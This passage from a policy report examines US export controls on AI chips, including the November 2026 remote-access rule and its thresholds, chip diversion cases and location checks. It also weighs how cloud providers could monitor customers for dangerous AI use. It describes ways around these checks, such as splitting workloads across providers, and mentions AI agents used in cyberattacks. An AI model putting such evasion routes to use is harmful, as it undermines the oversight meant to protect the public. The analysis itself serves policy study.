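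*Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies two technical flaws in this first version of the controls. BIS underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips, and it relied too heavily on the speed of the connections between chips, which manufacturers could easily adjust. The controls also aimed to keep Chinese factories from going beyond the 14- to 16-nanometre level (smaller numbers mean more advanced manufacturing), but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC.

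A Chinese company could also buy chips through a subsidiary in another country. From 17 November 2023, BIS therefore required a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company was. The 22 embargoed countries include China, Russia and Iran. This headquarters test is still the basis of the system.

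The Biden administration went much further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, sorted countries into tiers and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but took another 18 months to replace it. In the meantime, exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the headquarters test still applied. BIS added that honest data centre operators didn't have to stop using chips they already had.

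By then the administration had also made it easier to sell some chips to China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. A chip qualifies if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second and its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000. TPP, the measure of computing power in US export rules, is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 495 trillion such operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The H200 has the same TPP but faster memory. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, only just qualifies, and Nvidia's newer B200, at 36,000, does not.

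The exporter must also show that China and Macau will receive no more than half as many units as American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the buyer must screen remote users. The policy made it easier for a Chinese company to get H200s in Shanghai than in Singapore, because officials still normally refused sales to its foreign subsidiaries. Members of Congress were discussing limits on cloud access in the same month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that the two developments sent mixed signals.

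None of these rules clearly stopped a Chinese company from renting chips abroad. National Law Review (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all became top-ten importers of advanced American AI chips as tighter controls cut sales to China. Some of those chips may have been smuggled into China, but a company that could rent them openly had little reason to take that risk.

### The rule on remote access

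BIS responded in mid-November 2026 with an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule came into force on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

A supplier needs a licence when it knows that its chips or servers are going to a foreign data centre that gives more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies based in Macau or the embargoed countries, or owned from there. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips those companies can use at the data centre. A supplier also counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that its products are going to such a data centre. The requirement applies equally in Norway and Malaysia, and BIS will decide applications case by case. WilmerHale points out that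 data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

In the earlier example, a Singapore company rents out chips in Malaysia to a Chinese-owned firm. Before shipping the Singapore company another server, a supplier must find out how it checks its customers and whether any of them have owners in the listed countries. If the company can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives the Singapore company a strong reason to cooperate.

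The checks extend to customers' customers. Suppose the Singapore company instead rents its chips to a Japanese start-up, which trains a model for a company in Shanghai. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that this counts as access for the Shanghai company, as does merely supplying a model to a company there. This last part of the rule reaches well beyond renting hardware, and a chip supplier two steps away may find it very hard to check.

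Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips between connected sites. BIS adds up access across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work and resources as a single whole, even if only software connects them. For example, 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, so two linked sites that rented all of them to Chinese companies would exceed the limit.

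The controls also apply after a chip is delivered. If the Singapore company served only Australian banks at first and took on a large Chinese customer two years later, BIS would treat the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. The operator would have to apply even if someone else had imported the chips. A second National Law Review (2026) article says suppliers must warn buyers of this requirement. Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to companies from the listed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS has not defined "significant", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP.

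One exemption lets a data centre provide unlimited computing power for systems that only rank, filter or suggest products and content, such as the recommendations in an online shop, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. The exemption does not cover any system that generates text, images or software, so a supplier that relies on it needs to know what the chips are used for as well as who is renting them.

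The same rule changed which countries need a licence for the chips themselves, whatever anybody uses them for:

| Destination | How officials review applications |
|---|---|
| China and Macau, chips up to about H200 level | Case by case, if the exporter meets the January conditions |
| China and Macau, more advanced chips; other embargoed countries | Normally refuse |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (new) | Case by case |
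| United Arab Emirates | Normally approve, with no licence needed for deals between pre-approved companies |
| Most countries on two other US lists, for security and missile concerns | Normally approve |

BIS chose the five new countries because it thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up with prohibited users. A recipient in these countries with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States doesn't need a licence, but its supplier must report each month what it sent and to whom. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. BIS can add other countries. Countries that tolerate evasion could face penalties such as import restrictions, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

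### What fits under the limit

National Law Review's estimates show how little hardware it takes to exceed 12 million TPP:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

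In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s draw only about one megawatt, based on Sastry and colleagues' estimate of power use. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy more than twice that many H100s a year without a licence.

To convert the limit into FLOP, divide 12 million by 16, the number of bits in each operation. That gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>. A year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds. If the chips achieve 40% of their top speed, a year's work comes to:

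0.4 × 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> ≈ 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

A Chinese company could train a model at about the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a year without its data centre exceeding the limit. It would need more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, and about 53 years to train Grok 4. But the limit is fixed, and the same chips will be able to train better models as methods improve.

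Estimating how many agents the cluster could run takes more assumptions. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6 come to about 5,900 tokens a second per chip with short inputs and 150 with very long ones. If the cluster has 334 B200s that match these averages, and each agent averages 50 tokens a second, including pauses while its tools run, the cluster could run about 39,000 agents on short inputs or 1,000 on very long ones. The lower figure is more realistic for agents that work for hours.

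The cluster could run even fewer agents if each used more tokens per second. GPT-6.2 Astra used about 1,300 tokens a second when it attacked AISI's Zero Energy network. If all of those were output tokens, the cluster could run only about 40 such agents with long inputs, though the 1,300 may include text that the model read.

This is a tiny amount of compute for a national economy; Chinese companies own more than 1,300 times as much. The limit is low enough to affect almost any commercial cloud contract with a large Chinese company, but far too high to stop a small criminal group.

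The limit may also restrict training more than running agents. As the law firms describe it, BIS adds up access at one data centre or a linked group, not everything one customer rents from unconnected providers. Ten such providers could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company and stay under the limit. Those 7,000 chips would be much better suited to running agents than to training one large model. BIS might argue that a customer who coordinates the work has linked the data centres. An older control could also cover small providers, because BIS now interprets it as applying to any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the compute. It would apply to a site that rents 300 of its 500 H100s to one Chinese company, even though the site is well below 12 million TPP.

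Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that in November Nvidia told data centre operators to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies. A site with 100,000 H100s could meet that condition while renting 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times the official limit.

### Chips that never leave the United States

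The largest gap may be inside the United States. National Law Review points out that BIS's new control covers exports and transfers within foreign countries. A chip in a Texas data centre has not been exported, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 10,000 H100s there without anyone needing a licence under this rule.

The United States has much more power over a data centre in Texas than over one in Malaysia, which is one argument for the exemption. American officials can demand the operator's records or get a court order to stop a particular customer, and chips at American sites are also hard to divert. But the powers over operators and customers help only if officials know which customers deserve attention, and the new rule doesn't require anyone to tell them. Chips in Texas are also about as useful to a Chinese company as chips in Johor, which matters if the aim is to deny such companies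 computing power.

### Is renting out a chip an export?

BIS may have left out American data centres because its authority comes from a law on exports. For years it advised that this law didn't cover selling computing power. WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

The new rule gets around this by regulating the hardware according to its use. For chips still on their way to a data centre, this looks like a normal export control, since BIS already restricts many goods based on how the buyer will use them. The argument is weaker when the chips have been in Malaysia for two years and the only change is that a different customer logs in. BIS calls this a transfer within the country, although the chips haven't moved. WilmerHale also notes that, for data centres already serving Chinese companies,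 BIS doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licences would lift.

Congress has considered settling the matter by statute. The House voted 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 to let BIS control remote access (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027. BIS had argued for the bill, which is awkward for the agency now because a court might ask why it wanted a power it already had.

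BIS also claims that part of the restriction has applied since 2023. The headquarters test introduced that year covers chips exported "for an entity" based in a listed country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS holds that this wording has always covered chips that a Chinese company bought indirectly, and data centres where such a company was the main remote user. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

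This reading is plausible for a data centre built for a single Chinese customer, but much less convincing as an account of how everyone understood the law. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the House bill, had told Congress that existing controls did not apply to remote access, according to Global News. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Those claims will probably face their first serious test if the government tries to punish a company for a contract it signed before November 2026, because companies that need licences from BIS have an obvious reason not to sue first.

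The government was also divided over the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. The division matters because BIS, which seems to have been less keen on the rule, will probably do most of the work of applying it.

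Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, could soon provide a firmer legal basis. It would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and, in its revised form, remote access to them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the ban as permanent, while Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says it would last at least 18 months. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it has not yet voted on this year's.

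### How much compute is at stake

Nobody can measure the new rule's effect yet, since it came into force only on 19 November and existing data centres have until February to comply. But there are estimates of how much compute it could affect. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecasts that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard, which draws on a report by Nikkei Asia.

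Losing a quarter of its compute would be a large loss for China, but it might not set the country back for long because compute has been growing so fast. The world's AI compute has roughly tripled each year. If China's total grew at that rate, it would make up for the loss of a quarter in about three months, and the loss of a third in four to five months. The delay would be longer if rented chips account for much of the growth, as the forecast suggests. The loss would also hurt the leading developers more than average if they rent mainly to get Nvidia's best chips, which seems likely.

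American decisions about sales could matter more than the rental rule. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If all of them had been H200s, they would have added almost as much compute as Chinese companies already owned. The United States was prepared to license this increase in the same year that it decided to police contracts for 758 chips. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later stopped sending H200s to China. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the region in the three months to October, according to Eastland.

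### Chips that may have reached China anyway

Enforcement can be slow, as the Megaspeed case shows. The Singapore data centre company, a major Nvidia customer, rented computing power to Chinese companies from sites in Southeast Asia, and American officials suspect it of diverting advanced chips to China. According to Global News, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected the company's sites, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

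The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, until 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off. A supplier can stop sales on suspicion, but a government has to build a case first. The US government may also have worried about relations with Beijing. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed for that reason, but the department says it followed proper procedure.

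Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia is investigating whether anyone re-exported chips, and its trade ministry has promised not to let the country become a way around export controls. These are investigations, not findings of guilt. But two years after the first inquiry began, three governments were still trying to establish where the hardware had gone. Sastry and colleagues' case for governing chips depends on chips being easy to count, which is true only if someone keeps track of them after the sale.

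There are other signs of leakage. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia B300s, which no rule allowed into China, recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. Business Standard attributes the claim to his own research. His post is thin evidence about any one company. Even if he is right, a company may have rented the chips abroad when that seemed to be legal, rather than smuggled them.

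If DePue is right, however, the success of Chinese models is weaker evidence against export controls than sceptics think. They argue that withholding chips doesn't work because the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading closed ones. If Moonshot had trained its models on Chinese hardware, that short lag would be good evidence that developers can manage without the best chips. If it trained them on Blackwells, the lag mainly shows that the controls failed to keep those chips from the company, and better enforcement might widen the gap.

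About 43,000 H100s could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in three months, and that is roughly 4% of what Chinese companies already own. Even perfect enforcement would therefore struggle to prevent a single training run of this size. A government is years too late to do that, but it can still limit how many such runs China's developers attempt and how many customers they can serve afterwards.

### What Huawei can replace

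Controls are also less effective if the restricted country can make its own chips, and Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia in China by rated speed. Business Standard reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next major model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, with a target of 2027. If DeepSeek succeeds, withholding American chips will have less effect on at least one leading Chinese developer.

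Other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on CUDA, the Nvidia software that most developers use to program AI chips. Moving a big training run to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of the code, so a company that can still rent Nvidia chips may not bother. The November rule limits that option, which probably strengthens Huawei's position. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports an expert's view that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

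How quickly Huawei can fill the gap depends on factories. The 2022 controls on chipmaking machines may matter more than the controls on chips, because a country that cannot buy good machines must make fewer and worse chips or develop the machines itself. The machine controls need other countries' cooperation. Lawfare noted in 2022 that Japanese and Dutch companies could produce substitutes for some American equipment within months. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, even though it can't sell its most advanced machines there. The Match Act, another of the bills now attached to the defence package, would press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

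The US government has begun to withhold finished models too. The November rule abolished the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights, but American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026. Restricting access to models avoids the problem of counting chips, but it does nothing about models that Chinese companies train themselves or weights that anybody can download.

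### Checking where a chip is

The third bill in the package, the Chip Security Act, is meant to address diversion by requiring a way to check where exported chips are. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, wants every chip that leaves the United States to carry a tag showing which country it is in.

A chip could show roughly where it is by answering signals from computers in known places. Signals travel through cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a signal and gets the reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can cause the same delay as distance. The chip also has to identify itself with a secret key that nobody can copy to another device, or the wrong machine might answer.

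The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March 2026 doesn't require this method. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a self-described non-expert who read the text, points out that the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" audits at the buyer's site instead. Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, as they are for nuclear sites, because an operator who knows the date can hide the evidence. The criticism is fair, though officials could make the audits unannounced. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

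Nvidia has already started requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. A legal requirement would be harder to drop and would also cover its competitors. But the bill's central clause applies when chips are exported or transferred, so it may miss many already abroad. If the bill works, officials should be able to notice a missing shipment within days, instead of still looking for it two years later.

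Location checks would not detect remote access. When a company in Beijing rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip is still where its owner declared it to be. Officials have to rely on the cloud provider to find out who is using it.

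## Whether cloud providers can detect and stop dangerous use

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but only the company renting it out can identify who is logging in. Some researchers therefore want cloud providers to act as intermediaries for regulators, like banks, which must report suspicious payments, and airlines, which must check passengers' identities and turn some away. A regulator could reach most AI developers through a few cloud companies. Those companies can suspend a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

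In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) set out four roles for providers and judged how far existing technology would support them.

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect models, data and buildings against theft and sabotage | Good enough against opportunists, but not against expert, well-funded hackers |
| Record-keeping | Keep data on who used how much compute | Very feasible, because providers already collect most of it for billing |
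| Verifying | Check who customers are and whether their work matches what they declared | Likely feasible for identity, amount of compute and broad type of work, but not for details of code or data |
| Enforcing | Slow, pause or cut off customers who break the rules | Easy for a whole account, but not for one particular model |

Records would be useful even if nobody noticed the misuse as it happened. In the hypothetical attack on German hospitals, investigators would need the Singapore cloud company's records to trace the customer. Enforcement is cruder, because a provider that can't see a customer's code or data can't stop one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work running.

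### Checking who the customer is

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks require a company to establish who its customers are and who owns them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed such checks for anyone renting enough compute to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. The provider would collect the customer's registration documents, the names of its directors, and the nationality and identity number of anyone who controlled the company or owned at least a quarter of it. It would then check these details against government registers.

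The customer would also say what it wanted the compute for. If it claimed to be running a finished model but its usage looked like training, the provider would investigate. The provider would also tell the government about high-risk customers, such as companies on the Entity List or those asking for far more compute than today's leading models need. Egan and Heim designed the scheme to cover model development and left out inference.

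Proposals for cloud providers to detect dangerous use are modeled on banking rules, which had poor early results. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce banks' duty to report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Some customers then split their cash into transactions below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and Congress made that a crime.

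A developer could similarly divide a training run among several cloud providers. Heim and colleagues respond that a new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last. If regulators set the threshold just above current models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each, and few providers have enough chips. This argument is good for training but weak for inference, because hundreds of agents can work on separate clusters with little traffic between them. Providers could detect more of these divided workloads by sharing information about suspicious customers, though American competition law may restrict that.

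In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a US version based on two executive orders, including President Biden's order of October 2023. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small. The providers would also have to report foreign customers that trained large models with potential for malicious hacking. The government could order a provider to restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious hacking, but it could not order a provider to stop a customer from training a model that might become dangerous later.

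The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure firms, objected that the proposal had no coherent scope and ignored what providers can find out about their customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also objected, saying it expected that good security practices and programmes to deter abuse would work better than identity checks.

The proposal seems to have stalled. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no step after the consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which uses a copy from March 2025, lists it as not enacted. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's order. Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, chip suppliers are expected to keep records of foreign data centres' customer checks, as National Law Review explains, but those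 checks screen for Chinese and other restricted owners, not for dangerous use.

### What a provider can see

A company that rents out bare chips can measure how much computing its customers use, but it can't look at what they are running. One that runs the model for its customers receives every request and produces every answer.

| Information | Company rents out bare chips | Company serves the model |
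|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details and internet address | Yes, though customers can falsify much of it | Yes, with the same weakness |
| Amount of computation | Chip-hours, which customers can hardly falsify | Tokens for each request, including those used for reasoning |
| Power use and network traffic | Often | Only if it also runs the data centre |
| Which model is running | Not normally | Yes |
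| Requests and answers | No | Yes, though it may agree not to keep them |

Chip-hours are enough to set an upper limit on what a customer has done. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or about 2.6 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds. At a top speed of 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for each chip, the most it can perform is:

1,000 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 2.6 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

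At a more realistic 30% of top speed, the total is about 7.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Either way, the provider knows without looking at any data that the customer hasn't trained a model above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on these chips.

The meter readings also give some idea of what kind of work a customer is running. Heim and colleagues expected a leading developer's training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular traffic between them and little to or from the internet. They cite software that used such measurements to distinguish AI workloads across ten types of model with 95% accuracy. The researchers who tested it had mostly run the workloads themselves, on few kinds of hardware, so real customers' workloads would probably be harder to classify. Customers could also disguise their work, though this would usually make it less efficient.

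Even perfect classification of this sort wouldn't reveal what a model is for. An agent that looks for software flaws to fix does much the same arithmetic as one that looks for flaws to exploit. They differ in the requests they receive and in what they do with the results, and a company renting out bare chips can't see either.

Another company often operates between the cloud provider and the user. If a start-up rents chips and sells access to an open-weight model, the start-up can read users' requests but the cloud provider can't. Rules that apply only to cloud providers would not cover the company with the most useful information.

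Companies that serve models don't keep everything they see, either. According to Ansari, who reviewed vendors' documents from May 2026, OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and approved customers can have their content excluded. Google's standard period is 90 days. If investigators discover an attack four months after it happens, the relevant requests may be gone. The logs also show which region handled a request, but they don't prove where the chips were, which could matter if two governments claimed jurisdiction.

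### Combining identity, content and patterns of use

Goemans and colleagues describe three kinds of monitoring for cloud providers. Providers could verify customers' identities. They could also scan content automatically for signs of misuse, such as attempts to develop a pathogen, and look for unusual patterns of inference, such as a sudden jump in one customer's compute use.

Customer verification, content classifiers and compute monitoring are each weak alone. A verified customer can still do something dangerous, and a security company's requests can look just like an attacker's. A jump in compute use may only mean that a customer has launched a popular product. Goemans and colleagues think the methods are most promising together. If a classifier flagged dangerous content and compute use also jumped, the provider could inspect a few selected logs, unless the activity fitted the known business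 of a verified customer.

An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to people planning attacks. Its content scanner flags 90% of the harmful accounts and 1% of the harmless ones. Of the flagged accounts, 80% of the harmful and 5% of the harmless also show an unusual jump in compute. The provider then excludes verified customers with a legitimate reason for the work. This removes 90% of the remaining harmless accounts, but also 10% of the harmful ones, because some attackers have a good cover story.

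| Checks applied | Harmless accounts left | Harmful accounts left | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Content | About 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| Content and compute | About 500 | 72 | 13% |
| Content, compute and identity | About 50 | 65 | 57% |

Staff could read the logs of 115 accounts, but not of 10,000, and far fewer innocent customers would have their work read. However, the provider would miss 35 of the 100 harmful accounts instead of 10. The example also understates how many harmless accounts a real provider would have left at the end, because it assumes that the signals are largely independent. In practice, security researchers tend to trigger both the content scanner and the compute check.

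Compute is probably the weakest of the three signals. Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse will always need enough inference to stand out, and figures from 2026 support that doubt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on AISI's Zero Energy network used about 79,000 tokens a minute. Ansari reports that Anthropic lets customers in its highest numbered tier send up to 10 million input tokens a minute. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different companies' models, but an attack at that rate would use less than 1% of that allowance. It would be more noticeable on a new account, since the lowest tier allows only 30,000 input tokens a minute.

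This applies mainly to companies that serve models. A provider that only rents out chips can check customers' identities and patterns of use, but it would need their cooperation or new technology to scan content. Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable even then.

### How ready the tools are

Ansari's September 2026 review is the most systematic assessment of methods for governing models while they run. It covers six methods for monitoring, seven for verifying that the monitoring is accurate, and seven for enforcing rules. Companies already sell or use technology for fifteen of the twenty, including token counts, traceable accounts, output filters, usage limits and ways to suspend a running model.

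Two more methods could be ready in two or three years. One would run a model in a sealed part of a chip that can prove which software it is running. The other would infer the type of work from which parts of the model a request activates. Another two need perhaps five to ten years of research. Ansari rates the last method, measuring the energy each request uses, as speculative for governance.

The count of fifteen makes the field look more mature than it is, because a method qualifies if a major company uses the basic technology, even if nobody has shown that a regulator could rely on it. For instance, vendors can report a model's score on a safety test, but none signs the result in a way that would let an outsider detect a false report.

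Ansari then considered how well each method would work against opponents with low, medium or high capability in four positions: the developer of a model, the company or state that runs it, an ordinary user, and someone who retrains or modifies it. The methods work best when the operator cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. Retraining can remove the safeguards inside a model, but controls outside it, such as account limits, can survive.

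None of the twenty methods is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Most depend on the operator to keep honest logs and leave the controls on, but a state that runs the machines can falsify the logs and turn off the controls. Cloud monitoring therefore can't replace inspections or intelligence work in a treaty between rivals.

One author made these ratings. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen methods, agreed exactly on five, and rated the other two one step less ready. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, they scored 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. This is reassuring but limited evidence, and it covers only readiness, not resistance to opponents. The conclusion about states depends less on exact scores because it follows largely from who controls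 the machines.

### Privacy, cost and trust

Heim and colleagues call balancing privacy and safety a critical challenge, and expect particular trouble when providers have to report on foreign customers. They think their proposal eases the problem by covering a small number of companies doing very large jobs. Data protection law mainly protects people, and a company's total chip-hours reveal little about any individual. This argument doesn't apply to monitoring inference, because people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces, and a provider that scans requests for misuse has to scan those too.

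*A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, opposes broad know-your-customer (KYC) duties for AI. It argues that nobody can reliably separate risky cybersecurity work from routine work, so nervous officials would apply the duties to both, and some innovators would leave the field rather than accept the scrutiny. It recommends first trying higher penalties for computer crime, better-funded enforcement and stronger security practices. It accepts that identity checks may make sense for early access to the most advanced systems in critical areas.

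The warning about security work is persuasive because defenders need the same abilities as attackers. The alternatives are less persuasive. Penalties and better-funded police do little about an attacker in a country that won't cooperate, though better security would help against attackers anywhere.

Cost is another objection. Financial institutions spent an estimated $274.1 billion worldwide on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expected checks on compute to be much cheaper, because they would involve only a few large providers and their biggest customers. But checks with such a high threshold would not detect a $168 attack, and extending them to small jobs would probably make them more expensive and intrusive.

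Some companies have begun to check identities anyway. In April 2026, Anthropic started asking some Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that a request may appear when somebody uses certain capabilities or during routine checks. Many users complained about privacy, and some said they were moving to competitors, which didn't ask for ID for ordinary use.

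SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic described a narrower use of the checks in June. The change to its privacy policy would affect only a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would let them appeal. A law requiring every provider to run checks would remove the disadvantage of being the first to do so, at least within one country. It would also give people who dislike the checks another reason to use foreign services or open-weight models.

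Foreign customers also worry that a government could order a provider to hand over its detailed records. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used its intelligence powers to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Europe's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. As a possible compromise, providers could report a customer in an allied country to that country's own government, which would share some information with the US government.

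### Checking a model without reading its data

A feature of many new AI chips might ease the conflict between monitoring and privacy. These chips include a sealed area that even the owner of the computer can't look into, and they can produce a signed statement of which software is running inside. A developer could use this statement to prove to a regulator that it had run a required safety test, without revealing the model's weights or the developer's other work.

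Google's cloud business and Nvidia already sell sealed computing, but Ansari found that none of the four vendors in the review offered it as part of an ordinary model service. It can also make oversight harder, because cloud companies sell it to keep themselves from seeing their customers' data. Unless the law also requires customers to prove something about their work, the provider will know less than before. The proof covers only which program ran, not how it was used, so somebody may be using a legal agent to attack a hospital without the proof showing it.

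Zero-knowledge proofs would go further by letting one party prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, while keeping both the model and the input secret. Researchers have done this for small models, but Ansari reports that for leading models the extra time and computation are orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable.

Goemans and colleagues describe a cheaper approach, which is to scan requests with a very precise classifier and keep only those it flags. Companies that serve models could probably do this soonest, because they already process the requests. Customers would have to trust the company to discard the rest.

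### When there is no independent provider

The case for using cloud providers as intermediaries depends on the provider and the customer being different companies. Google trains and runs its models in its own data centres, so no outside company can check its declarations or cut off its access to compute. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies should keep the same records on themselves as they would on a customer. But a company that gains from rapid progress has little reason to report its own violations.

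Close partnerships have a milder version of this problem. Heim and colleagues point to OpenAI's ties with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon, where both sides profit from fast development. Anthropic also rents data centres from xAI, a competitor that might be glad to report a violation. But xAI earns a lot of money from the arrangement, and few developers would want a competitor to inspect their work.

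Heim and colleagues recommend direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for providers, which a regulator could tie to their supply of chips. The regulator would then have to do much of the work that intermediaries were supposed to do for it. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that these measures are still necessary. OpenAI had its agents' transcripts but learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. Better access to data would not have helped unless a person or software was checking it in time.

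Intermediaries can do even less when someone runs an open-weight model on privately owned hardware, because there is no account to suspend and no outside log to request. The sale of the hardware may be the only commercial record, and the main proposals for chip registries exclude consumer machines. Ansari treats such use as a limit on what the twenty methods cover, since the ratings apply to models that large commercial providers serve.
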